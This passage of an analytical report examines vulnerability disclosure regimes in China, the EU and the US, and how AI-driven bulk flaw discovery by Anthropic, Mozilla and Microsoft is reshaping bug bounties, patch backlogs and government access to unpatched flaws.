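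Independent researchers have no express duty to tell the ministry about a flaw, but if they report it to the vendor, the vendor must pass it on to the ministry within two days. Cary and Del Rosso describe the result as near-total collection of the flaws discovered in China, although finders can still stay silent or sell flaws illegally.

The head start this gives the state depends on how fast the vendor patches the flaw. F5 took 34 days to release patches for the nginx2root flaws. If F5 had reported them under the Chinese rules, the ministry would have known about them for 32 of those days.

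The duty can even make it risky for a vendor to examine its own product. Suppose an undiscovered flaw has a 10% chance of leading to an attack that costs customers $10 million, an expected loss of $1 million. The vendor could find and fix the flaw, but state hackers would then have a month to use its report. A 5% chance that they do the same damage in that month would reduce the expected loss to $500,000, but a 15% chance would raise it to $1.5 million, leaving customers worse off than if the vendor had never looked.

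### The route to the Ministry of State Security

The industry ministry must share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, China's national cybersecurity response center. CNCERT/CC passes flaws to partner organizations so that they can protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another partner is a branch of TopSec, the firewall maker whose products the NSA once exploited. Cary and Del Rosso describe it as a military contractor with links to the hack of the American insurer Anthem.

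The Ministry of State Security also runs its own flaw database, which does not depend on the 2021 rules. The number of companies supplying it grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 flaw researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the requirements for all three tiers and calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. The true number could be lower if companies miss their quotas, or much higher if they exceed them.

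Governments also get flaws from hacking contests. In 2017 China stopped its researchers from traveling to foreign contests, where vendors learned of the winning flaws and could fix them. It then set up its own contests, including the Tianfu Cup. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese cybersecurity firm, that mention a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the chats, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for that ministry.

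### Do the reports feed attacks?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The best evidence for this is older than the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry's database was unusually slow to publish serious flaws, probably because the ministry's hackers were using some of them. After Recorded Future published its findings, historical data disappeared from the database's website.

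Evidence about the 2021 rules themselves is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days, and it considered the rules a likely cause. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and the groups might have increased their attacks anyway.

From 2018 to 2020, CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws a year in its database for industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power stations. In 2022 it published only ten. Cary and Del Rosso suggest that CNCERT/CC was waiting for vendors to release patches. They also suspect that the industry ministry was not telling vendors about the flaws, in which case many patches would never come. One foreign company told them that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but receiving none that others had found. Meanwhile, reports from China had fallen sharply.

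American policy reduced flaw reports from some Chinese companies before China's rules took effect. As Cary and Del Rosso recount, the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) found that these companies reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on a trade blacklist.

Cary and Del Rosso show that organizations with ties to hacking can read the reports, but they do not trace any report to an attack. They argue that these organizations would be negligent not to use what they receive. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes that China "likely" has one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Both conclusions are plausible, but they are based mainly on who has access to the flaws and what they would want to do with them.

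The system may also help Chinese defenders. If security companies can read the reports, they can start detecting attacks before a patch exists. The ministry also helps some makers of mobile apps fix their flaws.

### Alibaba and Log4Shell

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information.

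Alibaba had followed coordinated disclosure practice by telling the vendor. The suspension was milder than a large fine, but it showed other Chinese companies that telling the vendor was not enough. Cary and Del Rosso take it as a sign that companies must also report flaws they find in other organizations' code.

### Microsoft's early warnings

A reporting law in one country can also affect flaws found elsewhere. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft patches them, so the companies can prepare defenses. In 2025, the program included at least a dozen Chinese companies.

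At a contest in Berlin that May, a Vietnamese researcher broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Microsoft sent details of the flaws to its partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on July 7, a day before Microsoft released its patches. The attackers got around the incomplete patches and broke into hundreds of organizations, including the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China.

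The timing led Dustin Childs, whose organization had run the Berlin contest, to suspect a leak from the program, and Microsoft investigated. The attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, since the contest had shown that SharePoint could be hacked. Even a leak from the program would not show that the 2021 rules were responsible, since an employee might, for instance, have sold the details.

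Microsoft still treated such rules as a risk, and in August 2025 it stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those partners now get a general description when the patch comes out. This gives a spy agency less information to exploit, but it also gives Chinese security companies less time to protect their customers.

### Europe's 24-hour rule

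The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They send the report to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to a national cybersecurity response team, usually in the country where they have their main EU office. The national team then forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold.

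The manufacturer has to send a brief warning within 24 hours and general information about the flaw and the attack within 72 hours. A full description is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, although small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

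In October 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to a draft of the law in an open letter. They feared that governments would use the reports for spying, that attackers would steal them, and that the duty to report would interfere with researchers' private work with vendors. Sending the reports to many places raises the risk of theft. If 27 national teams and ENISA each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 13%.

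The experts wanted manufacturers to report only after releasing a patch. The EU kept the 24-hour deadline but added safeguards. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that only a good-faith researcher has exploited. They can also ask the national team to delay forwarding a sensitive report. The most useful safeguard is that early reports contain little technical detail, so a spy who read one would learn roughly where to look but would not get a working exploit.

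The experts also wanted the law to forbid governments from using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The final law has confidentiality rules but no such ban. Still, it covers far fewer flaws than China's rules do, and at least one attacker already knows about each flaw it covers. Manufacturers can also examine their own products without having to report every flaw they find. They have less reason to investigate whether anyone is being attacked, because if they find evidence of an attack, they must report it within 24 hours.

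The duty has been in force for less than three months, which is too short to show whether it leads to faster patches or more leaks. The number of reports should be manageable, since VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws worldwide in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month.

### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The United States has chosen a voluntary system. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 2(d) directs the Treasury to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, to form a clearinghouse for security flaws. The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14.

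Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws found with AI, checks whether they are real and removes duplicates. Officials said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that engineers from government and industry would then rank the flaws and work on fixes. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, an existing platform that CERT/CC runs. There, CERT/CC can work on the flaw privately with the finder and the affected vendors.

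CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows the agency to publish a flaw from a VINCE case 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, if the vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule.

### Can the NSA use what companies submit?

Section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse only defensive tasks: coordinating searches for flaws, confirming the flaws found, and getting patches made and distributed. But the order does not prohibit agencies from using a submitted flaw for spying or attack. It requires the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting up the clearinghouse, but does not specify whether the NSA may read the reports. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which for the NSA include gathering foreign intelligence.

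Under CISA's rules, flaws reported through its disclosure program "are not subject to VEP adjudication," meaning that they do not go through the US equities process. CISA's process is supposed to end in publication. But the exemption does not stop another agency from using a flaw before CISA publishes it, and it may not cover reports that Gold Eagle receives but never passes to VINCE.

CERT/CC, which runs VINCE, belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Pentagon. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that such centers must be independent and are meant to be trusted with companies' secrets. They must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which in this case is the Pentagon, the department that includes the NSA.

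The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to a legal bar on using reported flaws for foreign espionage. It lets agencies use the information it covers only for listed purposes, which do not include espionage. The listed purposes are mainly protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. But K&L Gates warns that a report sent through a university's platform may not qualify for the law's protections. Congress had extended the law only until September 30, 2026, and a White House official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal.

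Unlike companies covered by China's rules, companies that submit flaws to the NSA can legally stop if they think the agency is misusing them. This gives the US government a reason for restraint, but the check is weak because a company that saw an attack using a flaw it had reported could rarely tell whether the attacker had read the report or found the flaw independently.

| System | Duty to report | Who receives reports | Time limit | Bar on offensive use |
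|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 rules | Flaws in a company's products | Industry ministry, which shares them with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | 48 hours | No effective bar on state hackers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting | National response teams and ENISA | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for general details | No explicit ban, but early reports contain little detail |
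| US Gold Eagle | None | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, with some reports going to CERT/CC | None | None in the order; the 2015 law limits the use of information it covers |

### Early access to AI models

Executive Order 14409 may help the NSA find flaws without relying on reports from others. Section 3 sets up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to give the government access to their most capable hacking models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director uses secret tests to decide which models qualify.

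The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the early access gives agencies time to study how a model could help with attack and defense. If an agency ran the model on common software, it could learn about flaws a month before outside defenders could look for them. If vendors then took another 30 days to release patches, the agency would have known about the flaws for 60 days.

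The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, so an AI company could ask for a ban on searching for flaws to exploit, though the order does not require one. Flaws that agencies find with a model would normally go through the equities process, whose board could vote to keep them secret.

### The case for a clearinghouse

The White House (2026) argues that Gold Eagle will reduce duplicate searches and help defenders patch the most important flaws before adversaries can exploit them. The government also has information that vendors lack, such as which industries foreign hackers are targeting. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that this could especially help local governments and other small organizations that cannot find flaws themselves.

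In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris agrees that a service that checked reports and removed duplicates could help overworked maintainers. But she points out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate searches only among its participants. It also can't produce one list of urgent patches that is right for both a hospital and a bank, because they use different systems and face different risks.

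She also worries that keeping so many unpatched flaws in one place would make Gold Eagle an attractive target. If it accepted 100,000 flaws a year and each took 60 days to fix, it would hold about 16,400 unpatched flaws at any time, far more than the few dozen that Healey estimated the US government was deliberately keeping in 2016. Delays in handling reports would increase the number. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts, and the outlet warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review.

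Alex Stamos told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing this work well, and that the government should rebuild CISA, which Congress had put in charge of warning people about flaws. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Moussouris objects to putting the Treasury in the lead because researchers and vendors have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically ask Congress to fund the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

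Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs a competing service, expects most finders to keep reporting flaws to vendors first and to use Gold Eagle only for those that need a national response. Companies may also hesitate to submit flaws they have not fixed. Shane Barney, a former government security official, wants companies that honestly report such flaws to have legal protection from lawsuits and penalties.

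Such protection would make reporting safer for companies, but it would not pay anyone to write patches. Moussouris therefore wants governments to make commercial vendors liable for flaws in their software and to fund open-source maintainers. She would also require companies that sell closed software to spend a share of their profits on the open-source code they use.

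## When AI systems find flaws cheaply and in bulk

Most of the incentives described so far took shape when flaws were expensive to find. In the earlier example, a finder could report a flaw for a $50,000 bounty or sell it secretly for three instalments of $50,000, and selling was worth $13,700 more. Suppose AI tools help so many other people search that the finder's chance of being first and the flaw's chance of surviving each three months without a patch both fall from 80% to 50%. Reporting is then worth $35,000 and selling about $34,400, so reporting is slightly better. But if AI also halves the $30,000 cost of building the exploit, selling is worth about $49,400 and becomes the better choice again.

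When AI systems find flaws in bulk, holding a flaw for later gets riskier because more people may find it in the meantime. Vendors are affected even more. They set up bounty programs to attract reports, and some now receive more than they can check.

### What one fix costs

Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

Total cost = G + V + I + R + T

G is the cost of generating candidates, or suspected flaws. V is the cost of validating them by reproducing each one and removing duplicates. I is the cost of proving impact, or what an attacker could do with the flaw. R is the cost of packaging a fix with a patch, tests and an explanation. T is the cost of triage, review and release by the software's maintainers. G and V grow with the number of candidates, while I, R and T grow with the number of real flaws.

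AI systems can already generate findings cheaply. Anthropic ran a thousand searches with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to selected users because of its hacking skills. The searches cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833. One finding was a flaw in OpenBSD, and the run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

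A smaller search shows how little the other costs depend on generation. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used its Claude Opus 4.6 model to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code. It sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 described real vulnerabilities. The table applies the cost model to a search of that size, with staff time at $200 an hour. The costs of generation and validation fall within ranges that Pesoli and colleagues suggest, and the staff hours for other steps are invented.

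| Step | Staff time | Original cost | With generation ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 112 candidates | none | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Validate them | 1.5 hours per candidate | $33,600 | $33,600 |
| Prove impact | 3 hours per real flaw | $13,200 | $13,200 |
| Package a fix | 8 hours per real flaw | $35,200 | $35,200 |
| Triage, review and release | 10 hours per real flaw | $44,000 | $44,000 |
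| Total | | $136,000 | $127,000 |
| Cost per accepted fix | | $6,180 | $5,770 |

A 90% drop in the cost of candidate flaws makes fixes less than 7% cheaper. Halving the time spent on validation and packaging would save $34,400, almost four times as much, so AI tools that reproduce flaws and draft patches could help vendors more than tools that only find flaws.

Cheap generation of candidates can even make fixes more expensive. If someone spends the original $10,000 on ten times as many candidates and only 5% are real, people have to validate 1,120 candidates to get 56 fixes, at about $10,400 per fix. An outside finder who sends unchecked candidates leaves most of that cost to the maintainers, who in open-source projects often do the work unpaid.

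### Firefox and SharePoint

Mozilla later used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 Firefox security flaws from all sources. It could fix this many partly because it already had tools for handling flaws after they were found. Pesoli and colleagues describe a system, built on Mozilla's existing automated testing tools, that ran searches in parallel, removed duplicates, tracked each flaw, and checked patches before release.

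An organization that fixes its own code also avoids the delays of coordinating with an outsider. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on a weaker model. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

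Microsoft could not keep up with the flaws even in its own code. ProPublica obtained slides and viewed a recording from an internal meeting in mid-May, which showed that Mythos had uncovered 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint in April alone, and even more in the first half of May. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, turn to the important ones in August, and leave about 300 moderate ones until after that.

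Managers told the engineers to work toward May 31, when they expected the rest of the world to catch up with Mythos. This worked like a disclosure deadline, although nobody had threatened to publish the flaws. The pressure came from expecting attackers to find the same flaws soon, which makes each day of delay more dangerous for users. Microsoft later played down the date and would not say how many of the flaws it had fixed. Across all its products, it released more than 200 patches in June, which experts called a record, and more than 600 on July 14.

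Microsoft's practice of fixing the most serious flaws first has a weakness. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that a company that leaves minor flaws for later may be underestimating the danger, because an attacker can combine four of them into one serious attack. Only seven of the flaws in the July release were rated low or moderate, and attackers were already exploiting one of them. Microsoft replied that it has long considered such combinations when assessing flaws, and that AI is making it rethink some of its ratings.

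Financial incentives also affect the size of the backlog. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft treats security repairs as a cost and new products as a source of profit, so it is reluctant to assign its best engineers to patches. Cheaper discovery does not change that preference. Microsoft says it has invested heavily in staff and in AI tools for triage.

### curl stops paying for reports

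Small projects have fewer people to handle the reports. curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, had run a bug bounty since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, project leader Stenberg (2026) announced that payments would stop on January 31, after people had flooded the project with worthless AI-written reports.

A bounty can make sending reports profitable even when most are rejected. If an AI system writes each report for $1 and one in a hundred earns $500, the sender makes $4 per report on average. The maintainers may spend an hour rejecting each of the other 99.

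curl also moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub. In a weekly email on February 12, Stenberg (2026) noted that reports had become less frequent, though some junk still arrived. The move proved to be a mistake, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem for curl by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all were written with AI. Of these reports, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was getting more than one report a day by late May. At one report a day, with 15% of them real, curl would confirm about 55 flaws a year, close to Stenberg's forecast of nearly 50 for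 2026.

It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed. It removed the financial incentive to submit junk reports, but AI models were improving at the same time, and people from more than 25 other open-source projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. curl also received far more good reports while paying nothing for them, so easier searching must have mattered more than the size of the reward. Removing rewards could still drive away some experts, and Oyama and colleagues note that Stenberg acknowledged this risk in 2025.

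Better reports take longer to handle because a maintainer cannot dismiss them at a glance. The curl project closed its reporting channels from July 1 to August 3, 2026. Stenberg called the break the "curl summer of bliss" in *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Anyone who found a serious flaw on July 1 had to keep it secret for a month or publish it without a patch.

Since October 26, Stenberg has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in curl publicly, keeping only more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so this greatly reduces confidential work. But it also lets attackers see minor flaws before a patch exists, and they can combine these with other flaws in an attack.

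Nobody knows how long the surge in reports will last. In the comments on *High-Quality Chaos*, a reader quoted Mozilla's view that software defects are finite and that it is becoming possible to find them all. A developer of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, described clearing a backlog that included flaws more than ten years old, and expected fewer reports once it was gone. Another reader objected that programmers keep adding new flaws, though fewer of these will reach users if programmers run AI checks before each release.

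### Deposits, caps and bans

Other programs have kept their rewards and made it harder to submit a report. Oyama and colleagues list several of the new rules:

- Immunefi limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns money.
- Cantina requires a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam and refunds it if the researcher made an honest mistake.
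- Code4rena sets stricter limits for researchers with poor records.
- Bugcrowd permanently bans people who mass-submit weak reports. Its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks.
- GitHub requires a working demonstration of each flaw.
- The Node.js program on HackerOne blocks newcomers who have no record of valid reports.

Anthropic has a similar rule for flaws in its own software. Its bounty terms require everyone who reports a flaw to supply a working demonstration, and allow Anthropic to close AI-written reports that are false or only theoretical.

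A deposit discourages careless reports much more than careful ones. With a $50 deposit, someone who has a 1% chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise loses the deposit can expect to lose about $40 per report. An expert with a 60% chance of winning can expect to gain $600 and gets the deposit back after an honest mistake. Requiring proof is a less precise way to separate careless reports from careful ones. The security company GitGuardian found leaked private keys, but triagers closed its reports without payment because it had not shown that the keys worked. Showing that would have meant attacking someone's system.

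Oyama and colleagues add such rules to the race between researchers and attackers described earlier, to find out when the rules help a vendor. In their version, researchers pay a cost to take part, so they join only if they expect to earn it back. Attackers don't pay this cost because they never submit a report. The vendor also pays a triage cost, β, for each unit of researchers' search effort, since more searching produces more reports.

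In the paper's main example, a stricter rule cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9 and their total effort by 60%. Attackers then win more of the races. The vendor saves money on bounties and triage, and its total cost changes by:

Change in cost = 1.18 − 5.58β

The rule hurts the vendor if β is below about 0.21 and helps it if β is higher. β is measured in model units that don't convert to dollars, so a vendor can't look up which side of the threshold it is on. The existence of a threshold is more robust than its exact value, since one appeared in all 14 sets of numbers that Oyama and colleagues tried. Vendors with more to lose from an attack also lose more from the rule. If triage costs nothing, the rule costs a vendor 0.51 when a successful attack costs it 10, and 11.01 when an attack costs it 100.

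The benefit depends on the vendor leaving its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a vendor that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the rule, because lowering the bounty is a cheaper way to reduce the number of researchers.

A platform may not notice the harm. With fewer rivals, each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the program can look healthier while attackers find more flaws. Vendors can protect themselves with a simple test. The rule has certainly helped if:

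Savings > cost of one successful attack × fall in valid severe reports

Suppose a rule saves $500,000 in triage and bounties, but valid severe reports fall by four. If each attack cost $100,000, the rule would be worthwhile even if attackers found all four unreported flaws, because the losses would total $400,000. If each attack cost $1 million, we couldn't tell whether the rule was worthwhile without knowing whether attackers had found any of the flaws.

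The model's largest omission is junk reports, which the rules are mainly meant to reduce. It assumes that every report comes from a researcher who is actually searching for flaws. It also assumes that attackers win most races. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the attackers' share of wins to between 5% and 50%, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so the rules would help more vendors. In their comparison, filters that remove bad reports still do better than barriers that burden every researcher, provided the filters rarely reject good reports.

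### Google lowers some rewards and raises others

Google has changed its bug bounties to reflect what AI can find. In 2026 it cut rewards for many Chrome flaws, some to a tenth of the old amount, according to SecurityWeek. After a surge of AI-driven submissions, it also began phasing out some bonuses it had introduced the year before. A complete exploit chain for Chrome still earns up to $250,000.

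Google is aiming its rewards at kinds of flaws that automated tools struggle to find. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M exploits* reports a new top reward for taking over a Pixel phone, including its security chip, without any action by the user. An attack earns up to $1.5 million if it survives a restart and up to $750,000 if it doesn't.

The cuts carry little risk for flaws that AI finds easily, because several people will probably report such a flaw even at a low price, and a broker will not pay much for something others are about to find. The cuts are riskier for flaws that AI finds only with an expert's guidance, since that expert may now earn more by selling to a broker. Google expects its total payments to exceed the 2025 record, so it is moving money toward difficult work without cutting its overall budget.

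Google has reason to keep the top rewards high because a crude exploit falls short of one that a government would buy. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two working exploits. Both worked only in a test version with security features removed, and Firefox's normal defenses would have stopped them.

### The flaws that Anthropic knows about

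An AI company that searches other people's software for flaws also ends up knowing about flaws that haven't been patched. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and says that more than 40 other organizations also received access to Mythos Preview.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. Applicants must meet Anthropic's security criteria, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). Since October 6, security teams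 have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and existing partners are moving to one of these levels. OpenAI has a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber.

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the program. Under that rule, a company that found a flaw in a shared library could not freely warn others who used it. Anthropic changed the terms in May. Partners may now tell other companies, governments, open-source maintainers or the public, as long as they disclose responsibly, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026).

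The 129,000 verified flaws mentioned earlier came from participants in the program. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, and publishes counts of the flaws it has found with Mythos Preview and other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
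| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of those findings. At least 28,000 candidates had reached neither an outside firm nor a maintainer. About 4,100 more appear to have passed review but not reached maintainers, though some of those were duplicates or already known.

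Anthropic is adding candidates to the list faster than maintainers can patch them. Around the end of August, the list held 26,153 candidates, of which 421 had patches. By November 2, Anthropic had added about 11,800 more and maintainers had patched another 208, or one for every 57 new candidates. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, and several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

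The firms confirmed 94% of reviewed findings, but that figure may also overstate the share of useful reports because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) recounts that Mythos initially listed five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed, and curl's team accepted one. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

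### No deadline for the queue

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for maintainers on flaws Anthropic reports before January 1, 2027, and the 30- or 45-day deadline described earlier on later ones. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible seven-day extension. A maintainer who does not respond within 15 days can expect Anthropic to involve an outside coordinator.

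The policy sets no such deadline for Anthropic, which aims to notify maintainers "as soon as possible" but also promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without trying to agree on a pace. If a project has 200 findings and can handle five a week, reporting them all takes 40 weeks. Sending all 200 at once would only move the backlog to the maintainers, so the delay is reasonable if Anthropic reports the most dangerous flaws first. But other people can find the flaws in the meantime. Garrity found 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

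More money for maintainers would shorten the queue. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Credits mainly make it cheaper to find candidate flaws, unless people use them to validate flaws and write patches. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced another $35 million in credits, partly for patching. AI companies, software vendors and others have also backed Akrites, a shared response team for important open-source projects. *Policy Pulse* reports that it began in June.

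Maintainers can also sign up to have Anthropic scan their code, and those who do have at least agreed to receive the results. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how curl joined this service in the fall.

### How Anthropic commits to findings it can't reveal

Anthropic publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes, the kind of fingerprint Charlie Miller used to establish a claim to an exploit. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the method:

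1. Anthropic writes a file describing the flaw, including the project, the faulty code, the severity and the steps for reproducing it.
2. Anthropic publishes the file's hash, which it calculates with a standard formula called SHA-3-512.
3. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, it adds the date of discovery, the severity ratings and the status.
4. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic names the project and releases the file. Anyone can run the formula on the file and check that the result matches.

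Changing even one letter of the file would change its hash, so Anthropic cannot quietly rewrite an old finding. Outsiders can also compare the date of discovery with the date of the patch and ask why a flaw took so long to fix.

The hashes do not show whether the list is complete. On November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A flaw that the company decided to keep would be missing. The hashes also do not prove the dates, which come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day an entry appeared. An outsider would need a saved copy of the ledger to prove when a hash first became public. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public never learns what it described.

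Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries and found totals that did not match, such as 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Anthropic has since corrected some figures, and in November it lowered three totals after finding many duplicates. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in the spring that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Some of those details are now in the ledger, but most are still secret.

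### A company's stock and a state's

An unpatched flaw poses the same danger to users whether Anthropic or a government is holding it, but the two have different reasons for holding flaws and face different checks.

| | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Why it holds flaws | It is waiting for reviews, reports and patches | It wants to use them for spying, policing or attack |
| Size | Thousands of confirmed flaws and many more candidates | Dozens in 2016, by Healey's estimate |
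| Who decides | The company, under its own policy | A board of government agencies |
| What the public sees | Regular counts, hashes and eventually details | One count of disclosed flaws, for fiscal year 2023 |

Anthropic benefits when flaws are patched, because patches support its case that AI can make software safer. It also benefits from finding many flaws, because the findings help advertise the models and security tools it sells. If criminals find a flaw while it waits to be reviewed or reported, users bear most of the loss, as they do when a spy agency keeps a flaw secret. Anthropic could therefore spend too little on review and reporting without intending to stockpile flaws.

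No outside body can order Anthropic to report a particular flaw. The company could change its policy, and a government could ask for its list of flaws or try to force the company to hand it over. Anthropic already works closely with the US government in some respects. Babu reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government even as it moved away from Anthropic's products.

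Both kinds of stockpile attract thieves. Anthropic's is larger and more people handle it, including six outside security firms, although a leak at one firm need not expose everything. The damage from a theft depends on how many of the flaws the thief could have found without it. If someone steals details of 4,000 unpatched flaws and could already have found 10% of them with other tools, the theft reveals 3,600 new ones. Once public models can find 80% of them, the same theft reveals only 800. Stealing the AI model itself could do more lasting harm, because the thief could use it to search new code after vendors had patched everything on the list.

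### Are attackers using the flaws that AI finds?

So far, attackers have used few of the flaws known to have been found with AI. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws that had become public by the end of June 2026 and found evidence of attacks using 14, or 1.3%. Across all software, the number of flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4% of the number published. VulnCheck concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others.

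With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because the 1.4% includes attacks on flaws published years ago, while many of the AI-found flaws were new and attackers had had little time to use them. Of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in those six months, only about 200 (0.6%) were attacked within a month. AI-found flaws might therefore be attacked more often than others of the same age, although some of them had been public for longer than a month.

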